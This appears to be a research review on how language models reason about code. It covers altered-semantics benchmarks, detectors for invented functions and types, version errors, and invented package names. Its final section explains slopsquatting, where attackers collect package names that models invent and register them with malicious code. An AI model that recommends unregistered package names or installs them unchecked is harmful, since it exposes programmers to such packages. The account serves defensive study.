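In C\*, every variable starts at 0. Under the ordinary rules, the program adds 4, 6 and 8, so `sum` ends at 18. Under the swapped rules, `<=` means "greater than or equal to". Since 3 is not greater than or equal to 8, the loop never starts and `sum` stays at 0.

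If `i` starts at 8 and `r` is 3, the loop runs under the swapped rules. Under these rules, `+` means subtraction and `==` means "is not equal to", so the `if` statement selects odd numbers. `%` (remainder) and `=` keep their usual meanings.

| `i` at start of pass | Remainder after dividing by 2 | `sum` after the pass | New `i` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, so skip | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 1, so subtract 7 | −7 | 6 |
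| 6 | 0, so skip | −7 | 5 |
| 5 | 1, so subtract 5 | −12 | 4 |
| 4 | 0, so skip | −12 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, so subtract 3 | −15 | 2 |

The loop stops because 2 is not greater than or equal to 3, leaving `sum` at −15. Someone who remembered every change except the one to `==` would subtract the even numbers and get −18. Someone who remembered only the change to `<=` would conclude that the program never ends, because `i` would keep growing. A model can therefore give a wrong answer by falling back on an operator's usual meaning just once, even if it applies the new rules correctly everywhere else.

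### Final values on short programs

The table shows how often models predicted every variable correctly on the human-written programs. The models received the K rules in every column except "no rules". DS-Qwen 32B is a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Model | No rules | Ordinary rules | Ancient characters | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason | 68% | 78% | 38% | 2% |
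| DS-Qwen 32B | 84% | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped symbols than with ancient characters, as expected if the symbols' usual meanings were interfering. Telling Llama-3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its score from 29% to 75% under the ordinary rules, but with swapped symbols its score went from 4% to 3%. The model presumably worked through the steps more carefully but still used the usual meanings.

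The style of the rules also affected the results. With swapped symbols, QwQ 32B scored 71% when it had the K rules and 7% when it had the small-step rules. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63% against 41% with the K rules. If habit alone explained the errors, the two sets of rules should have given similar scores, because they make the same swaps.

To check whether the models could read the notation, the researchers gave them multiple-choice questions. The models had to match a formal rule to one of five English descriptions, or a description to one of five rules. Most of the wrong options were closely related to the right one, such as the rule for evaluating the left side of an addition instead of the rule for computing the sum. Most models got nearly all of these questions right, even with swapped symbols, but Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 80% to 90%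 when choosing among small-step rules. Most models could therefore read a single altered rule, though the questions didn't test whether they would keep applying it throughout a program.

The ancient characters take several tokens each, which makes the prompt much longer, but this did not cause the lower scores, at least for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers replaced the characters with unfamiliar symbols that take one token each, the model's scores fell slightly instead of rising.

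### Does supplying the rules help?

With the ordinary rules, most of the reasoning models gained 5 to 16 points on the short programs when given the K definition. GPT-5-mini could not improve because it already scored 100% without the rules. Models that answered directly got worse. For example, Qwen2.5 32B fell from 50% to 29%, perhaps because the long definition interfered with its predictions.

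Part of the gain may come from a difference between C\* and C. Some of the benchmark's programs rely on variables starting at 0, which can be undefined behaviour in C. The prompt tells models to answer "error" if they think a program has undefined behaviour, so a model that knows C but hasn't seen the definition of C\* has a good reason to answer "error" incorrectly. Without the definition, it could not have known that variables start at 0 in C\*.

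Supplying the rules helped little on longer programs. On the translated programs, the three models tested gained at most 3 points. On the generated ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73% to 69% with the K rules, and GPT-5-mini fell from 57% to 51%.

### Longer programs

Swapping the symbols also did more damage on the generated programs. These are the scores with the K rules:

| Model | Translated, ordinary | Translated, swapped | Generated, ordinary | Generated, swapped |
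|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 83% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 76% | 51% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 69% | 26% |

Swapping the rules lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 3 points on short programs, but by 43 on generated ones. An answer counts as wrong if even one variable is wrong. On average, Gemini got 94% of the variables in a generated program right under the ordinary rules and 53% under the swapped ones. That 53% is much higher than the 26% of generated programs it got entirely right under the swapped rules, but it is still a large drop from 94%.

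Generated and translated programs both run for a median of about 180 to 190 steps, so the length of the run can't be the main reason the generated ones are harder. The generated programs do have far more code, and a model has to find the few lines that run.

### Naming the rules and writing out the run

In the rule-listing task, the model receives a single statement and the current values of the variables. Suppose `n` is 100 and the statement is `while (n <= 0) { halt; }`. The correct answer is six small-step rules, which enter the loop, start evaluating the condition, move to its left side, read `n`, evaluate the comparison to false and exit the loop.

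With the K rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% on this task under the ordinary meanings and 98% with swapped symbols. DS-Qwen 32B dropped from 79% to 66%, much less than its drop from 93% to 21% on final values. Its drop was probably smaller here because many of the rules in each list, such as the one for reading a variable, don't involve the swapped symbols. The task also requires much less computation.

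Writing out a whole run was far harder. Seven of the 11 models never produced a completely correct one, even for the short programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score with the small-step rules, 35% in both altered versions of the language. It scored 32% in the ordinary version, so changing the meanings did not lower its score.

The 35% score counts only runs in which every step was right, and the median run has 20 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 20-step run correctly about 36% of the time. Gemini also predicted the final values correctly for 99% of the same programs with the same kind of rules, so it could usually work out what a program does without being able to list the official steps. The 99% figure is more relevant to checking whether a behaviour claim is true, and the 35% to using the model's explanation as evidence,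 because a checker could reject the explanation even when the answer was right.

### Is the program valid?

So many models scored zero on full runs that it was hard to tell whether they had failed to understand the rules or had made a slip in a long answer. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a task with a very short answer. In PrEx (Program Executability Prediction), the model decides whether a C\* program is valid and, if it isn't, names the rule it breaks.

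The researchers took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five invalid versions of each, giving 2,946 programs in total. The errors were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, taking the remainder of a division by zero, and using an undeclared variable. For example, they made a square-root program set `n` to 0 inside its loop and then divide by `n`. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

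Each cell gives a model's accuracy with ordinary rules, swapped symbols and unfamiliar symbols, in that order. All results are for the K rules.

| Model | Human-written | Translated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 / 77 / 98% | 98 / 75 / 92% | 89 / 58 / 68% |
| Ministral 3 14B, told to reason | 99 / 79 / 91% | 97 / 78 / 81% | 88 / 54 / 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, told to reason | 99 / 81 / 72% | 95 / 75 / 52% | 73 / 48 / 24% |
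| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, told to reason | 69 / 49 / 32% | 58 / 36 / 23% | 47 / 31 / 22% |
| Ministral 3 3B, direct answer | 61 / 47 / 14% | 44 / 33 / 10% | 24 / 26 / 14% |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns learned in training instead of systematically applying the rules. The fall in accuracy with swapped symbols is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because only one of the five errors, division by zero, involves a swapped symbol. Under the swapped rules `*` means division, so `3045 * 0` is a division by zero that looks like harmless multiplication. A model that missed all of these errors and was otherwise perfect would score 83%, so missing them could account for most of the fall from 99% to around 80% on the short programs. The researchers did find that accuracy on division by zero dropped under the swap.

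In PrEx, unfamiliar symbols reduced accuracy more than swapped ones for most models, but the opposite was true when models predicted final values. The unfamiliar symbols replace the words `break` and `continue`, which the swap leaves unchanged, and accuracy fell the most on the two errors involving those words.

The most common mistake was to call an invalid program valid. On the translated programs, this accounted for 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's 822 failures. The test makes this mistake more likely because five out of six programs are invalid, but it would also do more harm in practice, because the model would tell a programmer that code runs when it fails. Other answers were nearly right. In one case, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B recognised that a program took the remainder of a division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, and the researchers counted this as wrong.

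### From altered rules to real languages

Programmers don't use languages where `+` always subtracts, and a model that fails on swapped symbols may still describe C or Python accurately, because what it has learned to expect is usually right in a well-known language. But the experiments show that a correct answer about a well-known language is poor evidence that the model worked it out from the rules, so its accuracy may not carry over to cases where the rules are unusual.

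Milder conflicts between habit and rules occur in real code. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* gives the example of a Python class that redefines `+` as subtraction, so adding objects that hold 10 and 3 gives one that holds 7. The same symbol can also mean different things in different languages. For example, `7 / 2` is 3 in C but 3.5 in JavaScript. The mistake about `[10, 9, 1].sort()` is similar, since a habit from Python gives the wrong answer in JavaScript.

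However, models are trained on a lot of JavaScript and can learn separate patterns for it. The swapped test is closer to cases where training provides no suitable pattern, such as a company's private language, an operator that someone has redefined elsewhere in a project, or a rule that changed after the model's training ended. Even then, only a few rules would normally conflict with the patterns the model has learned, whereas the benchmark reverses most of the operators at once. The drops of 40 points or more are therefore probably larger than an assistant would show in ordinary work.

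Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show that the problem isn't inherent in language models. It scored 97% or 98% on short programs with swapped symbols, depending on the style of the rules. Its score of 26% on the generated programs suggests that it may do poorly on long code, but those programs contain about 800 lines of nested loops and meaningless arithmetic, which few people write.

Neither study tested the strongest current models. The newest models in PLSemanticsBench date from 2025, and PrEx used only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Today's leading models would probably do better with swapped symbols. But in the October 2026 test, GPT-5.6-sol with high reasoning still got 23% of the longer runs wrong in ordinary Python and C++.

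An assistant can avoid most of these errors by running the program. It still has to predict the result when it has no tool for running code, or when the code is a fragment that can't run by itself. In those cases, there is better evidence for letting the model reason at length and asking it about short pieces of code than for adding the language's rules to the prompt.

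## Detecting invented functions, arguments and types

Suppose a coding assistant writes `statistics.average(prices)` in a Python program. Python's `statistics` module has a function called `mean` but none called `average`. A checker can catch this error without running the program, by comparing the name with the list of names the module defines. This is called a *static* check. It works well when the code makes explicit where a name should come from, and less well when the checker has to infer it.

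### Looking names up in the official interface

Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, built a static checker for Android code written in Java. When part of Android's programming interface becomes deprecated (still available, but due for replacement), developers have to rewrite the code that uses it, and they often ask a language model to do this. For example, an app used to state what kind of sound it was playing by passing a number to `setAudioStreamType`. The newer `setAudioAttributes` needs an object that the app must first put together. One model's attempt looked roughly like this:

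```
new AudioAttributes.Builder()
    .setStreamType(AudioManager.STREAM_MUSIC)
    .setContentType(AudioAttributes.CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM)
    .build();
```

The first line creates a builder, a helper object whose methods each record one setting, and `build()` returns the finished object. But the builder has no `setStreamType` method, and the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` doesn't exist.

To detect such errors, the tool needs a symbol table. Tileria and colleagues generated one from the official interface specification that comes with Android's development kit. The table lists the public classes, their constants and methods, and each method's return type. Many methods are inherited from a parent class. `Button`, for instance, gets `setText` from `TextView`. The tool copies inherited methods into each class's entry in advance (called flattening the inheritance), so that every later check is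 a single lookup.

The tool then parses the generated code into a tree and extracts the constants, the single calls and the chains of calls. A constant needs only a lookup, which shows that `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` doesn't exist. For a chain, the tool works from left to right and keeps track of the current type. Here the chain starts with a new `AudioAttributes.Builder`, so the tool looks for `setStreamType` in that class's entry, doesn't find it and reports an invented method. If the model had written `setUsage`, which exists, the tool would have found its return type, `Builder`, in the table and looked for the next method in the same class. The tool also reports a broken chain if another call follows a method that returns nothing.

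A Java compiler would also catch both mistakes, but it needs a project it can build. The inspector works on fragments, as long as they show where each object came from.

Tileria and colleagues tested it on 51 migrations by each of two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B. The prompt named both the old and new functions, so the models only had to write the code around the new call. Two of the researchers judged the results by hand.

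| | Qwen2.5 | Codestral |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong migrations, out of 51 | 32 | 36 |
| Wrong migrations with an invented name | 26 | 21 |
| Inspector's precision | 100% | 100% |
| Inspector's recall | 73% | 90% |
| Precision of GPT-5-mini as a judge | 67% | 50% |
| Recall of GPT-5-mini as a judge | 67% | 56% |

The inspector mostly missed calls that used a real method name with the wrong argument types. It also did poorly on callbacks, which are functions the app supplies for Android to call later.

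The first recall figure corresponds to 19 of 26 migrations with invented names, and the second to 19 of 21. The inspector therefore flagged 38 of the 68 wrong migrations, and a developer who accepted every unflagged migration would have accepted the other 30. Nine of those 30 contained an invented name that the inspector missed. The remaining 21 used only real names, so no symbol table could have flagged them.

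GPT-5-mini had no list of names to consult, and other small models have the same difficulty. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), three small OpenAI models judged almost 100,000 pieces of code with planted hallucinations. All three models missed the invented import in 83.5% of cases, and they all missed other kinds of hallucination about half the time. Comparing the code with a correct solution doesn't work well either. One migration with an invented name scored 0.96 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity, because a single wrong name hardly changes the text.

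### Type checkers for Python

Python programs usually don't state the types of their variables, so a checker has to infer them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well this works on programs written by Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. All six are far behind today's leading models. The tasks came from three benchmarks that require libraries: DS-1000, which covers data science, and ODEX and BigCodeBench, which are broader.

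The researchers ran the programs and counted a failure as an "imaginary feature" if Python reported a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute (a name attached to an object) or a type error. They then compared four detectors that used only the code. Mypy and Pyright are standard type checkers, and Pyright infers more of the types that the code leaves out. The third detector was a grammar that listed which names may follow a prefix such as `np.`, built automatically from the libraries' docstrings (descriptions inside the code). The fourth was a language model, o3-mini, which predicted whether the program would run.

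| Detector | Lowest recall for imaginary features | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 14% | 85% |
| Mypy | 3% | 70% |
| Grammar | 6% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 78% |

The ranges are wide because recall depended heavily on the model and the benchmark. Pyright did best on Claude 3's DS-1000 programs and worst on GPT-3.5's BigCodeBench programs. The grammar missed the invented argument `punctuation_pattern` in `CountVectorizer(...)` because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly, so the call didn't start with the library's name.

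Miranda-Pena and colleagues report a precision of 100% for imaginary features in every case but one, where it was 98%. The figure seems to cover only programs that had an imaginary feature, where a flag can hardly be wrong, so it doesn't rule out false alarms on other programs. Over all programs and all kinds of error, Pyright's precision ranged from 28% to 95%. For GPT-4's BigCodeBench programs it was 34%, so about two thirds of the programs it flagged had no error.

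The tools also flagged some programs correctly by chance. The researchers checked 200 imaginary features from each benchmark by hand to see whether mypy or Pyright had flagged the program for the right reason, and judged whether any static tool could plausibly have caught the problem.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of a static tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
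| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is an estimated upper limit for static methods, and existing tools are well below it. The most promising improvement would be to track how values change type as they move through a program.

Some of the errors above the ceiling come from unclear task descriptions rather than hallucination. For example, some BigCodeBench tasks require a function that processes a "dataset". The model writes code for a pandas dataframe (a table with named columns), but the test supplies a NumPy array, and the program fails with an error that looks like an invented feature. Unclear descriptions of inputs or outputs accounted for more than a third of the sampled cases in ODEX and BigCodeBench, but only 1.1% in DS-1000.

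According to the paper's abstract, models used non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, but the detailed results give a similar range, 8.1% to 44.9%, as a share of *errors*. As a share of all responses, the paper gives 5.4% to 22.2%, for the three small models only. For GPT-4 on BigCodeBench, the rate can be calculated as about 7.5% of all responses, since about 20.4% of its programs failed to run and 36.6% of those failures involved a non-existent feature.

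### From detection to repair

Once a checker has found an invented argument, a model can try to fix it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave o3-mini the programs that had failed and asked it to repair them, with or without the help of a type checker. These are the results for GPT-4's programs:

| | No repair | o3-mini alone | o3-mini with Pyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, program runs | 76.8% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
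| DS-1000, program is correct | 47.7% | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| BigCodeBench, program runs | 79.6% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| BigCodeBench, program is correct | 46.0% | 47.2% | 46.1% |

Repair made more programs run, but few of those became correct. With `CountVectorizer`, for example, deleting `punctuation_pattern` removes the error, but the program still has to handle punctuation some other way, and the checker's error doesn't show how. On these two benchmarks, Pyright's warnings didn't help o3-mini. On ODEX, they helped slightly with the programs of the three larger models.

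The evidence that imaginary features resist repair is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. They based that conclusion on imaginary features' share of the remaining failures, which they found stayed about the same or rose. For GPT-4 on BigCodeBench, the share went from 36.6% to 35.4% when o3-mini worked alone, but there were fewer failures, so imaginary features fell from about 7.5% of all responses to 6.2%. On DS-1000 the share itself fell, from 8.1% to 1.9%. The evidence for resistance is strongest for the small models on ODEX, where the share rose sharply, in Gemma's case from 23.8% to 51.0%.

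### What static checks miss

Some names are created only when a program runs. If a pandas dataframe `df` has a column called `price`, a program can refer to it as `df.price`. The column names usually come from a data file that the checker does not read. A checker that accepts every such name will miss a column the assistant made up, but one that rejects unknown names will flag valid code.

In other cases, the name exists for some types of value but not others. In pandas, `df[cols]` is a single column if `cols` is one column name, but a table if `cols` is a list of them. A table has a `columns` attribute and a single column doesn't, so `df[cols].columns` fails if the user chose a single name.

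Type information can also be too coarse. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give the example of `np.random.choice(a=[(3,3),(3,4)], ...)`, which is meant to pick one of two pairs at random. NumPy raises an error because it requires a one-dimensional list here, but the type descriptions that the checkers use don't state the number of dimensions.

The largest gap is a real function used for the wrong purpose. In JavaScript, `prices.sort()` passes a symbol-table check because arrays do have a `sort` method, but the call puts the number 10 before 9. A subtler example from Android is `setUsage(AudioAttributes.CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC)`. Both names exist and the method accepts any integer, but the constant belongs with `setContentType`, and `setUsage` interprets its value, 2, as a voice call. This mistake is easy to overlook. Tileria and colleagues suggest the same combination as the correct version of their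 audio example.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tried to measure how many hallucinations can't be detected by checking names. They gave 17 open models 270 requests that nobody could satisfy, such as using a compiler option that doesn't exist or counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses. By the researchers' classification, 47% of the hallucinations would have failed when someone tried to install, import or compile the code. Another 43% used only real names and would have run, but a comment, a function name or the explanation claimed something false. Ordinary requests would give different proportions, because many of these were chosen to be mathematically impossible. Even for a feasible Java request, though, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study,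 made up the standard-library methods `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` and `BlockingQueue.shutdownNow`, both of which checking a symbol table would catch.

### What running the code adds

Running a program settles many of the cases that a static check can't. By then the data file is open, `cols` has a value, and NumPy counts the dimensions itself. But a run tests only the lines it reaches:

```
def typical(prices):
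    if len(prices) > 1000:
        return statistics.average(prices[:1000])
    return statistics.median(prices)
```

A test with ten prices passes, because it never reaches the third line. The invented function causes an error only when someone supplies more than 1,000 prices, perhaps months later. A type checker reads every line and reports `average` immediately, so it makes sense to use both methods.

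A run can also reach every line and still miss a mistake. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies upgrades in which every call still works but some results change. One example is Python's `sum()`, which became more accurate for decimal numbers in version 3.12. `sum([0.1] * 10)` used to return 0.9999999999999999 and now returns 1.0. If a company's new totals must match the ones in its old ledger, a program that keeps calling `sum()` is wrong. A test that adds 1.5 and 2.25 would still pass, because both versions return 3.75.

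The study covered 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. For each task, Chen and colleagues assembled possible repairs from prepared pieces of code, ran them all, and judged them against the old program's behavior on the old version. Checks on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. When the researchers added one input based on the release note, the figure fell to 6.5%. With up to three inputs that GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote from the release note, it was 7.0%.

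The result was less clear when models wrote whole programs instead of choosing among prepared pieces. Among wrong programs that ran without errors, the extra input cut acceptance from 51.7% to 11.4% for those written by gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for those written by GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are uncertain, but a stronger model's remaining mistakes may well be harder to catch.

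### When the answer depends on the version

A function call can be right in one release of a library and wrong in the next, so a checker has to load the release that the project uses. Benchmark tests also have to run with the right release. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each problem specifies a release, and the benchmark runs the model's answer with that release installed.

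One problem requires a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the argument `bw`, which that release had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The largest commercial models of early 2025 mostly solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Showing a model the error from one visible test raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the hidden tests from 48.8% to 65.9%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 44.2% to 68.0%.

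Deprecated features are awkward to score because they often still work. The test for the violin plot explicitly rejects `bw`, but a test that checked only the chart might accept it. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore reports a strict score for such problems, which accepts only current functions, and a lenient score, which also accepts deprecated ones. Its best customised model scored 26.8% on the strict measure and about 5 points more on the lenient one.

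A more recent benchmark, VersionExec, runs the same 316 tasks with older and newer releases of 13 libraries. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) found that models solved about 10 percentage points fewer of the tasks with the older releases. Given only the task, Kimi-K2.5 solved 41.4% with the newer releases and 31.5% with the older ones. This is a problem for companies that keep old versions installed for years.

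In VersionExec, models that saw only the task failed 737 times. Only 97 of these failures were errors about a missing name or attribute, the kind a name check is meant to catch. Another 227 were errors about an argument's type or value, some of which a type checker might have caught. The other 413 were assertion errors, which normally mean that the program ran but its result failed a test.

### How often 2026 models invent names

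In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed rates for recent commercial models. For 29 releases of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, they recorded which public functions existed and which arguments each took. They took the names from the official documentation and checked them by installing and inspecting each release, so they can classify a model's answer by looking it up, without running any code.

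In one task, the model fills in a missing function call in real code, given a description of the function and the library's version. These are the results for functions that changed between releases:

| Model and library | Intended function | Another real function | Function from another release | Function that never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, PyTorch | 90.4% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
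| GPT-5.5, NumPy | 84.5% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5, SciPy | 89.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, PyTorch | 77.1% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, NumPy | 78.8% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, SciPy | 79.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.5 rarely invented a function. More often, it chose a real one that differed from the original programmer's choice. Some of those choices may have been acceptable, since libraries often offer several ways to do the same thing, but a lookup can't be used to identify which ones. Misra and colleagues allow for this by counting any answer that passes the tests as correct.

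Errors were more common with arguments. When GPT-5.5 had to list all the arguments of a changed function from memory, 4.0% to 6.3% of the arguments it gave, depending on the library, belonged to a different release. Another 6.1% to 16.2% were not in any release's definition of the function, though some of these may be valid, because certain functions accept arguments that their definitions don't list. In ordinary calls, the rates fell to 1.5% to 2.2% for arguments from a different release and 2.4% to 5.0% for arguments not in any release's definition, probably because a model can leave out arguments it is unsure of.

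Telling the models which version to use made almost no difference in LibEvoBench and had a small, uneven effect in VersionExec. Kimi-K2.5 gained 3 to 4 points when the prompt named the library and its version, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 2 points on the older releases and lost slightly on the newer ones. The models seem to lack the facts that would let them use the version number.

GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 now have stronger successors, and the main LibEvoBench tests allowed no tools or reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues let three models reason about PyTorch, the scores rose, but the models still did worse on functions that had changed than on stable ones. An agent with tools could inspect the installed library instead of relying on memory. Cipollone and colleagues argue that it will do so only if it detects that it might be wrong, and a model with no information about a change has no reason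 to check. A type checker that runs automatically on every file avoids this problem for invented names and arguments, because it checks calls regardless of the model's confidence.

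## Invented package names and the attackers who register them

A symbol table for Python's standard library is hard to tamper with, because only the Python project can add a function such as `statistics.average`. But anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python, or on npm, the one for JavaScript, and neither reviews first uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). If a coding assistant invents a package name, an attacker can publish a package under that name, and the assistant's false claim that the package exists becomes true.

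A program checks a name by sending it to the registry over the web. The registry returns status code 200 and the package's details if the name is taken, or 404 if it isn't. The result applies only to that exact name at that moment.

Slopsquatting takes advantage of this. An attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names in its answers and checks which ones return 404. The attacker then registers one of these names and uploads malicious code. Later the model gives the same name to a programmer or an agent, who runs `pip install` or `npm install` and gets the attacker's package instead of an error message. The malicious code can run during installation. Registration is free, and Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160. The word dates from April 2025, according to Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package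 Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined it from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelt package names.

### The 2024 baseline

The attack is worthwhile only if models invent names fairly often and repeat them. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured both in *We Have a Package for You!*, using 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript from three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 open models. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages.

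Code often doesn't list the packages it needs, and only 7% of the answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code required and, separately, which packages the task required. They compared all the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were not on the lists. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. There were 205,474 different invented names. The true figures may be slightly higher, because an invented name that someone had already registered counted as real.

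To measure repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker can find the persistent names by repeating prompts. Restricting the models to their most probable tokens didn't help, presumably because a persistent name is itself highly probable.

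However, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, so an attacker who registered one would usually have reached only that model's users. Most of the names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two single-character changes of a real package's name, and nearly half needed six or more. npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, as Durnas notes in *What is Slopsquatting?*, but such a rule would not stop most of these. Another 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages, so the models had apparently confused the two languages.

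### What reduced the rate in 2024

Spracklen and colleagues rejected filtering out unregistered package names as a defence against attackers, because a name passes the filter as soon as an attacker registers it. A list of approved packages would be safer, but someone has to keep it up to date.

They tested three other methods on two small open models. For retrieval, they built a database of 65,000 statements about what popular packages are for and added the five most relevant to each prompt. In the second method, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid and, if it answered no, had it try again up to five times. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on earlier answers that contained no invented names.

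| Share of package names that were invented | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Model checks its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking hardly helped CodeLlama because the model classified most names as valid, including invented ones. Fine-tuning reduced invented names the most, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. For most programmers, fewer false package names would not make up for a drop as large as DeepSeek's.

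### Checking 2026 models against the live registries

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which produced 199,840 answers in total. The first three versions of the paper compared the package names in these answers with old lists. Version 4, from November 2026, checks the names against the live registries and replaces all the earlier figures.

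Churilov looked up each name in two independent ways, for example through two different PyPI interfaces, and repeated both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups found no such package. If the two methods disagreed, it counted as unknown. This protects the result against a temporary fault or an error in one index.

The lookups took place more than six months after the models had answered, so some packages could have been created in between. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer, and treated a name as invented if the package was registered only afterwards. Without this rule, every successful slopsquatting attack would have made the model look more accurate. The rule also kept real packages from being counted as invented. Of the 2,464 names that Churilov looked up, 161 belonged to packages that had existed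 when the model answered but were missing from the old lists.

A Python package and the module inside it can have different names. For example, a program that uses the image-processing package `opencv-python` contains the line `import cv2`. A checker that searches PyPI for `cv2` may find nothing and report an invented package, even though the code is correct. Version 4 leaves such a name off its list of invented names if it appeared only in import statements and a published table links it to a real package. The name stays on the list if any model used it in an install command, because `pip install` fetches whatever package has that exact name.

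Under this rule, 26 of the names counted as invented by all five models turned out to come only from correct import statements. The rule was the largest correction for every model, and all the corrections together lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. Some errors probably remain because the table covers only about 1,157 common import names.

### Why the worst model can also look like the best

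Churilov reports the share of package mentions that were invented and the share of all answers that contained at least one invented name. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate on the first measure and the lowest on the second. The last column below is calculated from Churilov's figures and excludes answers with no usable code.

| Model | Invented share of mentions | Answers with an invented name | Answers with no usable code | Share with an invented name among the remaining answers |
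|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini refused or gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. Those answers contain no package names, so they don't affect the share of package mentions that are invented, but they do lower the share of answers that contain an invented name. When they are left out, the model is in the middle of the group.

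The share of mentions is more useful to someone who already has a package name and wants to know how far to trust it. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, so both figures are weak evidence of how the model performs at its best.

All five models fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. Churilov concludes that the leading models do about as well as the best ones did two years earlier, and that DeepSeek, the open model, is no longer worse than the others. The comparison over time is rough, though, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models to list packages, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. Some of the prompts may also have been in the newer models' training data, which would make those models' measured rates too low.

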